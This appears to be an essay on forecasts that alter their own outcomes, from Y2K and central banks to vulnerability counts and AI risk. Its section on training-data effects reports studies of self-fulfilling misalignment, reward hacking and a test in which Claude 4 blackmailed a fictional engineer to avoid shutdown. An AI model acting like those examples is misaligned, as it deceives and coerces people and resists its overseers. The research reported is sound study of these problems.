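The Senate committee called the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising" and offered several explanations. Countries that started late could copy the methods of those that started early, and they may have done more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised. Bennett added that many people abroad were too embarrassed to report their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Embarrassment may explain why small faults went unreported, but a long power cut is hard to hide. Quiggin asks why Australia, which spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, didn't also wait and copy others.

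Another of Quiggin's arguments is weaker. The consultants Gartner had estimated that 35% of the failures would occur during 1999, as computers began to process dates in 2000. That implies about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. Critical systems had no reported failures in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs. But many organisations had already repaired their critical systems by then, so the lack of reported failures in 1999 was partly a result of the warnings.

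The forecasts improved when people tested equipment. In late 1998 experts expected 2–3% of the chips built into machines to fail, but tests in late 1999 pointed to 0.001%. This suggests that people had worried far too much about lifts and power stations. The case for repairing old payroll and banking programs was much stronger, and Quiggin agrees that a few critical systems needed repairs.

Incentives favoured repairing too much. A manager who recommended waiting would take the blame for any failure, while one who recommended checking everything could credit the repairs if nothing happened. Tabarrok predicted the opposite. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin's *Y2K* found that hardly anyone had changed their mind and nobody had done a serious evaluation.

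### When forecasters expect a rescue

Forecasters can avoid looking wrong by allowing for the precautions they expect. But then their forecasts may be useless to the people who have to take those precautions.

Suppose a regulator oversees AI systems. If it does nothing, each system has either a 5% or a 60% chance of causing a serious accident. Intervening cuts the 60% to 5% and makes no difference to the safer systems. Forecasters know which systems are dangerous and expect the regulator to intervene on those. They therefore forecast 5% for every system, so the regulator can't tell from the forecasts which ones need intervention.

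If the regulator takes the 5% forecast as reassurance and does nothing, the dangerous system's risk stays at 60%. If the forecasters publish 60% instead, the regulator acts and makes the forecast wrong, which is the prophet's dilemma again.

If 20 of 100 systems are dangerous, a regulator should expect 16 accidents if it never acts and 5 if it always acts. But always acting means 100 interventions, 80 of which achieve nothing. The forecasters know enough to prevent that waste, but the regulator can't get that knowledge from their forecasts. The circularity problem is this loss of information, which occurs when decision makers rely on forecasts that already account for their decisions.

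Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, found a problem with a proposal that central banks should set policy using private forecasts of inflation. If everyone trusts the bank to keep inflation at 2%, private forecasters will predict 2% regardless of what trouble is coming, and the bank can't learn from their forecasts which interest rate would achieve it. In their model, when a bank strictly targets these forecasts, there is usually no set of expectations consistent with its policy. They concluded that private forecasts may contain useful information, but that the bank ultimately needs its own model of the economy.

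The problem grows as the decision maker relies more on the forecast. In *Central Bank Forward Guidance and the Signal Value of Market Prices*, Morris and Shin (2018) recall the economist Paul Samuelson's comparison of a central bank watching the markets to a monkey reacting to its own reflection. In their model, traders have private information about the economy, know the conventional wisdom, and try to guess what the bank will do. The bank combines the traders' average view with its own survey data. The table uses the values from their numerical example, with the bank's error calculated from their formula.

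| Bank's weight on the market | Traders' weight on their own information | Bank's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.31 |
| 63% | 42% | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

The bank does best when it gives the market a weight of 63%. If it relies entirely on the market, traders ignore what they know and repeat the conventional wisdom, so in this example the bank does no better than if it had ignored the market.

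*Government intervention and information aggregation by prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2011) treats the problem more generally, distinguishing corrective actions, such as rescuing a weak bank, from amplifying ones, such as closing it. When a government bases a rescue on its own information, the prospect of rescue reduces traders' risk, so they bet more heavily on what they know and prices become more informative. If the government relies on prices instead, traders lose some of that protection and bet less. For moderate corrective actions, the government therefore does best to commit in advance to relying on prices less than it will want to after seeing them. Even an official who overrates the government's own data can help. For amplifying actions, the government does best to commit to relying on prices more, because closures based on its private information add to traders' risk.

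### Ways out

Forecasts that anticipate a regulator's response can still be useful if the regulator has its own evidence, even if that evidence isn't very precise. In *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009) consider a company's board that watches the share price to decide whether to replace the chief executive. A middling price may mean that the executive is adequate, or that the executive is bad and investors expect a replacement. A board with a rough idea of the executive's ability can tell which explanation is right.

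The same reasoning works for AI systems if danger can take any value. Suppose the regulator wants to act on any system with an untreated danger above 55%, and action lowers the danger by 55 percentage points. A forecast of 8% could then describe a system with an untreated danger of 8%, which the regulator will leave alone, or one with an untreated danger of 63%, which it will fix. An inspector whose estimates are never more than 25 points off can tell which it is, and the forecast then gives the exact figure. Bond and colleagues found that a decision maker with less accurate evidence may act too often or too rarely and, if the evidence is poor enough, may be unable to learn from the price at all. In the simpler example, every forecast is 5%, so the regulator has to rely entirely on the inspector to identify the dangerous systems.

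Forecasters could also publish the chance that the regulator will act. A 5% chance of an accident means the system is dangerous if the regulator is 99% likely to act, but safe if the regulator is 1% likely to act. Bond and colleagues proved that, in their model, a betting market on the action would lead to the right decision even if the decision maker's own information was poor. Outsiders must be able to verify whether the regulator acted, and a real market would have to deal with bets by the regulator's own staff.

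The regulator could also watch a measure that its action would make worse, such as an AI developer's share price. Shutting down a dangerous developer would reduce the risk of an accident but also the value of the developer's shares. Investors who knew of a danger and expected a shutdown would push the price down for both reasons, so a low price wouldn't be ambiguous in the way that a low accident forecast is. In practice, share prices move for so many other reasons that they would give a crude warning at best.

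The most direct solution is to ask forecasters how likely harm would be if no one took precautions. They would then say 5% for safe systems and 60% for dangerous ones, and the regulator could act on the difference. Central banks have similarly published economic forecasts that assume unchanged policy, as Rudebusch and Williams (2006) discuss in *Revealing the Secrets of the Temple*. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional forecasts for AI too, partly because people who seem to disagree about the danger may really disagree about how much governments and companies will do to prevent it.

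Once the regulator has acted, nobody can check a forecast of how dangerous a system would have been without that action. In the example, the outcomes would test the forecasts for the 80 safe systems but not for the 20 dangerous ones. For those 20, the regulator would act the same way on an exaggerated forecast of 90% as on an honest forecast of 60%.

### Software flaws

Software flaws are frequent enough to give forecasters a track record. The public catalogue of known flaws assigns each one a number called a CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. In February 2026 FIRST, an international association of security teams, forecast how many new CVEs would appear that year. In the table, that forecast comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026), the June revision from Salivio's *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000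 CVEs* (2026), and the counts from Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026).

| | CVEs |
|---|---|
| 2025 total, the "no change" baseline | 48,150 |
| February forecast for 2026, median | 59,427 |
| February forecast, 90% range | 30,012 to 117,673 |
| June forecast for 2026 | about 66,000 |
| Count by 13 November 2026 | 100,222 |

The median forecast was more accurate than a forecast of "no change", but with seven weeks of the year left, the number of CVEs was already 69% above that median. The forecast's wide range was more realistic, though it may also prove too narrow. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, counted 57,883 CVEs in the first eight months. Another count that Cornelißen cites had reached 97,664 by the morning of 14 November, which implies about 540 a day since the end of August. At that rate, the year would end at around 123,000.

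Feedback from the forecast can't explain much of this error. A company that reads the forecast may hire more people to install fixes, but that doesn't increase the number of flaws that other people find. According to Cornelißen, Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI-assisted searching. But Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, found that almost all of the excess up to April came from two organisations that had greatly increased their output. Either way, the forecasters missed a change in the trend, as they did with AI benchmarks.

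The number of flaws is a poor measure of harm because attackers use so few of them. VulnCheck puts the exploited share at a steady 1.4% or so, which is about 670 flaws for the 2025 total and about 1,400 for the November count. If the share holds, exploited flaws have doubled along with the total. Zero Day Clock warns against dividing exploited flaws by total CVEs, since the number of CVEs has grown partly because more organisations can now issue them.

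No company can repair 100,000 flaws at once, and Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that severity scores aren't enough to decide which to repair first. A team that chose 5,000 at random would on average repair only 70 of the 1,400 that attackers use. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST runs, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. Salivio reports that FIRST urges organisations to use it when deciding what to repair.

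These forecasts guide repairs that reduce harm, but they may have little effect on the outcome used to score them. Suppose EPSS gives a flaw a 20% chance of being exploited, and a hospital repairs it the same day. The hospital is now safe from that flaw, but the flaw still counts as exploited if attackers use it against anyone else. Similarly, a hurricane warning can greatly reduce the damage without affecting whether the hurricane arrives.

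In November 2026, after publishing flaws in OpenEMR, software for medical records, VulnCheck set up decoy computers with those flaws in seven countries. Attacks on five of the flaws began within 24 hours, according to *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026). VulnCheck eventually saw attacks on eight flaws and added all of them to its list of exploited flaws. Because the attacks were on decoys, it would have listed the flaws even if every real clinic had already fixed them. The US government's list included none of the eight, so whether a forecast of exploitation counted as correct would depend on which list was used to judge it.

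The attacks also show that publishing a flaw informs attackers as well as defenders. A high EPSS score could do the same on a smaller scale by pointing attackers to flaws worth trying, which would make the forecast slightly self-fulfilling. But if many defenders repaired the flaw in response, attackers would have fewer targets, and the forecast would be self-defeating. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

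If repairs became fast and thorough enough to discourage attackers, EPSS would face the circularity problem. A model trained on the resulting data would give similar flaws low scores because few had been exploited. Defenders who trusted those scores would slow their repairs, and the attacks would return. Repairs are still too slow and incomplete for this to be the main worry, but forecasters would need to record how quickly people repaired each flaw to notice the change.

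### Estimates of extinction

Forecasters have no such record for human extinction. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause it by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports correlations close to zero, none statistically significant, between accuracy on the 38 settled short-run questions and views on long-term risks. People who had forecast well so far were not consistently more or less worried than the others, so the short-run results didn't settle who is more credible.

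That doesn't prove that short-run skill is irrelevant to judging long-term risks. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which left little variation in accuracy to compare with their views. A score based on 38 questions, some of them closely related, also contains a lot of luck, which pushes any correlation towards zero. More questions settle in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answer will be some evidence of who understood the pace of AI, but much weaker evidence of who understood its dangers.

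Even a perfectly accurate extinction forecast would be ambiguous, because

forecast = chance of action × risk with action + chance of no action × risk without action

A 1% forecast of harm could mean that the risk is 1% whatever precautions anyone takes. It could also mean that the risk is 20% without strong precautions and 0.5% with them, and that there is a 97.5% chance someone takes them. In the second case the forecast is low because precautions are likely, so if governments read the 1% as "safe" and the chance of precautions falls to 50%, the risk rises to about 10%.

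The gap between 3% and 0.38% could therefore reflect different views of the technology or of how people will respond to it. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* mentions the philosopher Stefan Schubert's term "sleepwalk bias" for underestimating how far societies adapt to a danger. Experts might have that bias, or superforecasters might overestimate how far societies will adapt. A single probability from each person isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

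Extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts, and survival would hardly help to decide between the groups. Suppose someone now thinks that 3% and 0.38% are equally likely to be right. If AI hasn't caused extinction by 2100, that person should raise their probability that 0.38% is right from 50% to 50.7%. If the experts had said 20% instead of 3%, it would rise only to about 55%. If the warning had led to precautions, even that small shift would be too large, because the experts could have been right about the danger at the time.

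The effect of year 2000 precautions could be judged partly by comparison with Italy, which prepared less than many other countries. For a global AI catastrophe, there is no comparable world where people ignored the warnings. Smaller accidents and tests of AI systems will provide some evidence about the steps that could lead to a catastrophe, but forecasters disagree about how likely each step is to lead to the next.

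### Warnings that add to the danger

A warning can also bring about the harm it describes. Levmore gives the example of a politician who predicts that a hostile country is arming for war. The politician's country builds up its forces, the other country responds, and both end up worse off. The politician looks wise, although a better leader might not have started the arms race.

A warning about AI can also raise the risk it describes if readers respond to the claim about AI's power and ignore the danger. "AI could soon be powerful enough to threaten a whole country" is a reason for caution, but to a general it may also be a reason to get such a system before a rival does. As an invented example, suppose the warning has a 30% chance of producing a treaty that cuts the risk by 4 percentage points and a 50% chance of speeding up the race, which adds 3 points. On average, the warning then raises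 the risk by 0.3 points. Nobody has good estimates of the real numbers, so we can't assume that stronger warnings are safer.

Very high forecasts may also make people resigned. Someone who believes that precautions would cut the chance of a disaster from 95% to 93% has much less reason to take them than someone who believes they would cut it from 30% to 10%, even though the danger is far greater. The response function could therefore rise and then fall, with hardly any precautions at 1%, many at 30% and few at 95%. A forecast of 95% could then be partly self-fulfilling. Publishing the risk both with and without precautions makes this less likely, provided that the precautions really would help.

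### Forecasts written into safety rules

In a few cases AI companies have promised to act on a forecast of danger. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated each model's risk before and after safeguards. The company promised to tighten its security if a model reached a "high" rating before safeguards, or if the company forecast that it would. This forecast therefore left out the effect of safeguards. A trigger based on the risk after safeguards would have had the circularity problem, because a forecaster who expected the safeguards to work would never have set it off.

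Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 used forecasts as a safety margin. Staff who tested whether a model was close to a dangerous level of ability also had to forecast informally whether further training would improve its results before the next round of tests. A model could therefore be too close to that level even if it was safe when tested.

Under the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign are asked to estimate when they will first build a model in a higher risk tier than any they already have. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on forecasts made with other companies. The estimate is a weaker trigger than OpenAI's because the main safeguards depend on the tier a model reaches, and the estimate mostly gives the company and the regulator time to prepare.

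All three rules leave the forecasting to the company that has to pay for the precautions. It knows more about its models than anyone else, but it can save money or time by forecasting a result just below the trigger. The company will test the model anyway, so its forecasts can be checked within months, unlike forecasts of extinction. An auditor with access to old forecasts and later test results could see whether the company keeps underestimating its models' capabilities.

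## AI systems that read and write forecasts

Forecasts of how AI will behave can affect that behavior in a way that has no equivalent in weather or ordinary markets, because developers train AI models on text that includes the forecasts. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection, much of it from the internet. The collection includes warnings that AI will deceive its makers, scenarios such as *AI 2027*, and novels about murderous computers. If the model learns from these that AI systems scheme, it may scheme when someone asks it to act as an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means that an AI pursues aims its developers did not intend.

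Early evidence came from narrow experiments. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites one in which models cheated more after training on documents about language models cheating at their tasks, and less after training on documents claiming that language models don't cheat.

### Four models with different reading

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test that covered a model's whole initial training. They trained four language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They varied only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most text about AI and about sinister thinking machines, which removed about 9% of the documents. The other two got the ordinary text plus about 1% extra documents about AI systems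 facing high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's extra documents and well in the other's. Other AI models wrote these documents in styles such as research papers, news articles and film plots.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions, one of them misaligned. An AI model wrote the questions from articles and textbooks on AI safety. For example, in *AI 2027*, an AI works out how to make its successor loyal to itself, and the matching question is whether the model would do the same. The extra documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

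| Text about AI in training | Matched questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The first two rows suggest that existing writing about AI makes models somewhat worse. But the filter removed fiction, news and research along with forecasts, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the forecasts.

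The extra negative text had a small effect on the matched questions and none on the others. Even the 51% is hard to interpret, because a model answering at random would score 50%. The extra positive text had a much larger effect, which carried over to situations the documents did not cover.

One more warning about AI can hardly matter this way, because the extra 1% was 5.5 billion tokens, equal to 110,000 reports of 50,000 tokens each.

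### The result that reversed

After this initial training, developers train a model further on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers before releasing it. When Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training, the model that had initially seen extra negative text ended up less misaligned than the one that had seen ordinary text. The model that had seen extra positive text was still the least misaligned. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned action on 9% of the matched questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

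So the same text was slightly self-fulfilling before the further training and self-defeating after it. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may be easier to train out of bad behaviour if it has already learned to recognise that behaviour. Timing also seems to matter, since some models that got the negative text only near the end of initial training stayed more misaligned.

Later work gives this explanation some support. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) placed descriptions of unsafe AI behaviour behind a special marker, and the models behaved better wherever the marker was absent. More of this text did not always help, though. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to limit the damage from reward hacking, in which a model earns high marks by exploiting flaws in its tests. A 70-billion-parameter model received about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as compatible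 with good behaviour, but it still became misaligned more broadly after it learned to hack.

The main experiment has other limits. Its models were far smaller than the leading ones, and each was trained only once because of the cost. The extra documents were artificial and closely matched many of the questions. The models also only had to choose between two written answers, which is much easier than managing someone's email for a week, and a model that chooses the right answer may still misbehave when carrying out a task.

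### Tests on larger models

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same idea on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. OpenAI gave one copy of the model 230,000 of the positive documents, another copy 230,000 of the negative ones, and a third copy none of either. It then trained all three on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, but gave them no safety training.

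On the original questions, the copies differed in the expected direction but by less than in the first experiment. On most tests of ordinary conversation, the positive and negative documents had similar effects, and the copies given either kind did at least as well as the copy given neither. On tests that required carrying out tasks, all three copies scored about the same on average. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document might help by making the model more aware of what misalignment is. If so, writing about the dangers of AI could make models slightly safer.

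Later training can also override what a model learned from documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI chooses crews for trading ships. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about a charter of fair rules, then on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. When fairness and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the examples to favour profit over the charter reduced this to 13%. The model still retained the charter's content and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before, so asking a model about its values may be a poor way to forecast what it will do.

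### Anthropic and the blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which AI models, including its own Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The Next Web (2026) quotes the company's researchers as blaming this behavior on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give a fuller explanation in *Teaching Claude Why*. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, so it didn't fully prepare the model to act on its own. They think the model then fell back on what its initial training had taught it about AI characters, probably including those in science fiction. In one test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which fits this account. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about admirable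 AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on documents about those principles persisted after reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

These results show that good stories can help, but they don't prove that stories about evil AI caused the blackmail. A direct test would be to remove those stories from the training data and train the model again, as Tice and colleagues did on a small scale.

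The documents a developer chooses can still make a large difference. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had learned from first.

Developers can also react to evidence themselves, which makes the feedback faster, as happened with the blackmail test. Anthropic found the problem and changed its training, and by Claude Opus 4.5 the blackmail rate on its tests of this kind was 0%. A prediction in mid-2025 that new Claude models would keep blackmailing people in these tests would have been wrong, because Anthropic had seen the same evidence and acted on it.

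Forecasters have little reason to keep their warnings off the internet. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, a model trained with extra positive text did about as well whether or not gloomy text was also filtered out. Developers can therefore offset gloomy writing by adding better examples, and they need to hear about a danger before they can fix it.

### AI forecasters against skilled people

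AI systems now also write forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals were more accurate. The table combines the results from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

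| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap between the teams had almost disappeared by 2026. Neither of that year's comparisons found a statistically significant difference, but this doesn't prove the teams are equal. The spring comparison used 99 questions, and Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −4.87 to 2.37. Nine of the ten individual professionals still beat every bot in the spring, and four did so in the summer.

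Results in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots, are similar. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and a bot came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In August, with the summer contest still running, bots held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, also reported a change of mind about whether language models could compete with the best human forecasters.

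### Beating the price on the screen

ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has led to more argument. It converts Brier scores to an index on which perfect forecasts score 100 and always saying 50% scores 50. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8.

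Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar websites. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from Cassi AI had become the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on these questions. The institute warned that its superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024. The AI systems answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

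Forecasters are also given a recent market price for each of these questions, and a system can do fairly well by repeating it. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* had already pointed out in April that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. Good Judgment sells forecasts made by people, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the figure came from the institute.

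Dominus (2026) used the market price as the baseline in *The Copier Line*. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price they were given. The institute's own basic AI systems scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but copying the price would have scored 70.9.

Cassi's system beat the price by 5.7 index points and the superforecasters beat it by 4.7, but whether that was luck is disputed. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the price. If none of them had a real advantage, about two should still have looked this good by chance, and exactly two did. However, Dominus notes that other people had singled out these two before the analysis, which makes luck a less convincing explanation. On that basis, Cassi's lead would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time, and the superforecasters' 1.7%.

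The best AI system may match skilled people and slightly beat the market, while most AI systems add no information to the market price. The superforecasters' result is also uncertain, since it rests on 57 questions. People who treat an AI forecast copied from the market price as independent confirmation of that price will become more confident without learning anything new.

### The same mistake in many places

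Combining forecasts from different people helps because some of their errors cancel out. Errors in AI forecasts may cancel out less. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 Metaculus questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. All three overestimated the chance of "yes" by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. The correlation stayed about the same when Spiro excluded questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

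The correlation of 0.77 overstates the problem because Spiro measured errors against what happened. When an event with a true chance of 5% occurs, every sensible forecaster misses in the same direction. Metaculus users had a Brier score of 0.084 on these questions, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 for the models. If the users' forecasts were as good as possible, all their error was bad luck that the models shared. Removing that amount from the models' errors leaves a correlation of about 0.5 between their avoidable errors, which is still high enough to matter.

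Suppose again that fifty analysts forecast whether a chip factory will open, and each extra point in their average forecast raises the chance of opening by 0.8 points. Each analyst is typically wrong by 10 points. If their errors are independent, the average is typically off by 1.4 points, which moves the factory's chances by 1.1 points. If they rely on AI models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by about 7 points, which moves the factory's chances by almost 6.

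A popular model can also have far more influence than any single analyst. If half of the analysts copied one model, raising its forecast by 10 points would raise the average by 5 points and the factory's chances by 4. The model's feedback strength would be 0.4, compared with 0.016 for a single analyst. An update could reach all its users on the same day, before other evidence could correct it. Harford is uneasy about accurate forecasts coming from systems that the world's most powerful companies control, because people often make predictions to shape the future.

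So far there is little evidence that AI errors have spread to skilled forecasters. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. People's forecasts did move towards the AI models' answers, but their movement towards the correct answers explained this. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It also took its second reading of people's forecasts in early 2023, well before the release of the models whose answers it used, so the forecasters could not have consulted those models. Metaculus users are also probably less likely than most people to copy a chatbot.

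Similar errors don't prove that people copied the models. Before ChatGPT, people already tended to overestimate the same kinds of events as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas. The models may have learned these biases from human writing. Five areas are too few to be sure, and the resemblance disappeared in the smaller set of later questions.

AI forecasts are now easy for people and machines to find. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes forecasts from three AI companies, with their reasoning, beside those of experts and Metaculus users. A bot that searches the web can read such pages before making its own forecast. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots in its tournaments to prevent copying, but nobody can hide every forecast on the internet.

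## Forecasting a question that reacts to the forecast

A forecaster who expects people to react to a forecast can still publish something useful. The main methods are to state what the forecast assumes people will do, separate the part of the question that people can hardly influence, keep the forecast secret for a while, and predict the reaction itself.

### Stating the assumed policy

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if people take, or don't take, a stated action. In the earlier Covid-19 example, officials ordered social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases exceeded 50%, so no single probability could be right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* shows that the forecaster can solve this problem by giving one probability with distancing and another without it. In a simplified version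 of the example, the probability of many cases is 100% without distancing and 0% with it. Both forecasts remain correct after officials see them and order distancing, because the forecasts affect cases only through that decision, and each probability already assumes what the decision will be.

The central bank forecasts mentioned earlier, which assume unchanged policy, use the same method. Suppose a bank that wants 2% inflation forecasts 4% if it keeps its interest rate at 3%. If the bank responds by raising the rate and inflation comes in at 2.3%, the forecast was still not wrong. The weakness is that nobody believes policy will stay unchanged. Companies set prices according to what they expect the bank to do, so a forecaster has to guess how they would behave under a policy they don't expect.

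Epidemic modellers and climate scientists usually publish scenario projections, which are conditional forecasts that rest on several assumptions. Climate scientists project temperatures for several possible paths of greenhouse gas emissions. In each round, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked several teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths up to a year ahead. Most rounds had four scenarios, which combined two levels of one uncertainty, such as vaccination, with two levels of another, such as how easily a new variant spread.

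Scenarios can also contain assumptions that contradict each other. *Estimating the effect of self-protection on transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 in Germany* simulated what would have happened in 2021 if people had taken no precautions of their own. The simulation kept government restrictions at their actual strength and timing, even though simulated infections were far higher than real ones. As the study acknowledges, the real government adjusted its restrictions to the state of the epidemic.

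### Scoring a forecast when the condition never occurs

Once the central bank raises its rate, nobody can observe what inflation would have been with a 3% rate. The simplest rule is to cancel that question, but then forecasters can say anything about policies they don't expect anyone to adopt.

Another approach is to score only the scenarios that turned out to be close to reality. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, did this for the hub's 14 public rounds. In seven rounds, an unforeseen variant invalidated the assumptions, after 22 weeks on average. The researchers dropped the weeks after each such variant took over, then kept the scenarios whose assumptions about vaccination and variants had come closest to reality, which left about 31% of the material.

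In those weeks the hub's combined projections did fairly well. Their 95% ranges contained the actual number of cases 79% of the time, compared with about 40% for a typical single model. Their error score for cases was 46% lower than that of a "no change" forecast, but 48% higher than that of ordinary forecasts made four weeks ahead, which could use newer data.

Choosing the scenarios afterwards favours the projections, because a team with four scenarios has several chances to be close. In 43% of comparisons, the scenarios and weeks that Howerton and colleagues judged most realistic did not have the best score, which suggests that some projections were right for the wrong reasons. They propose rerunning the old models with the conditions that actually occurred. If the central bank's model gives 2.1% inflation at the new interest rate and the actual figure is 2.3%, the model has passed a fair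 test, as long as nobody has adjusted it in the meantime.

Climate researchers can score a model on how much warming it predicts per unit of trapped heat, instead of on the total warming it predicts. Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming because it assumed that greenhouse gases would trap three extra units of heat, but they trapped only two and the world warmed by 0.6°C. The projection was 50% too high, but the model was right that each unit causes 0.3°C of warming.

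In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues applied both tests to 17 projections, the oldest from 1970. Ten were consistent with the temperatures that followed, and 14 were consistent with the warming per unit of trapped heat. The second test assumes that warming is roughly proportional to trapped heat, and it became unreliable for a 1988 scenario in which trapped heat stopped increasing after 2000, unlike in the real world.

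A similar test could help with forecasts of AI progress that assume no government slows it down. If a government did intervene, researchers could still check how much capabilities improved for each doubling of computing power. This test would be rougher than the climate one, because better algorithms also improve AI and researchers haven't agreed on a unit of capability.

Some scenarios cannot be scored because their assumptions never come true. *Scenario Design for Infectious Disease Projections* argues that such a scenario can still be well designed, as long as it answers its users' question. That is reasonable for planning, but the scenario provides no evidence of the forecaster's skill.

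### A pause that seems to cause catastrophes

A correct conditional forecast can still be a bad guide to action. In this invented example, AI companies sometimes pause development when a system looks dangerous, and a pause always halves the risk of a catastrophe.

- In 20% of cases the danger is evident. A pause follows 80% of the time, and the risk is 10% with a pause and 20% without one.
- In the other 80% of cases, a pause follows only 5% of the time. The risk is 0.5% with a pause and 1% without one.

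The table shows what to expect in 10,000 such cases.

| | Cases | Catastrophes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evident danger, pause | 1,600 | 160 | 10% |
| Evident danger, no pause | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| No evident danger, pause | 400 | 2 | 0.5% |
| No evident danger, no pause | 7,600 | 76 | 1% |
| All cases with a pause | 2,000 | 162 | 8.1% |
| All cases without a pause | 8,000 | 156 | 2.0% |

The correct forecasts are therefore 8.1% if there is a pause and 2.0% if there isn't. A reader who took these as the effects of pausing would conclude that a pause quadruples the risk. If companies believed that and never paused, the overall risk would rise from 3.2% to 4.8%. If they always paused, it would fall to 2.4%.

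The numbers are misleading because companies mostly pause when things already look bad, just as people who take medicine are on average sicker than people who don't. Statisticians call this confounding. Evident danger makes both a pause and a catastrophe more likely, so a pause is evidence of higher risk even though the pause itself lowers the risk.

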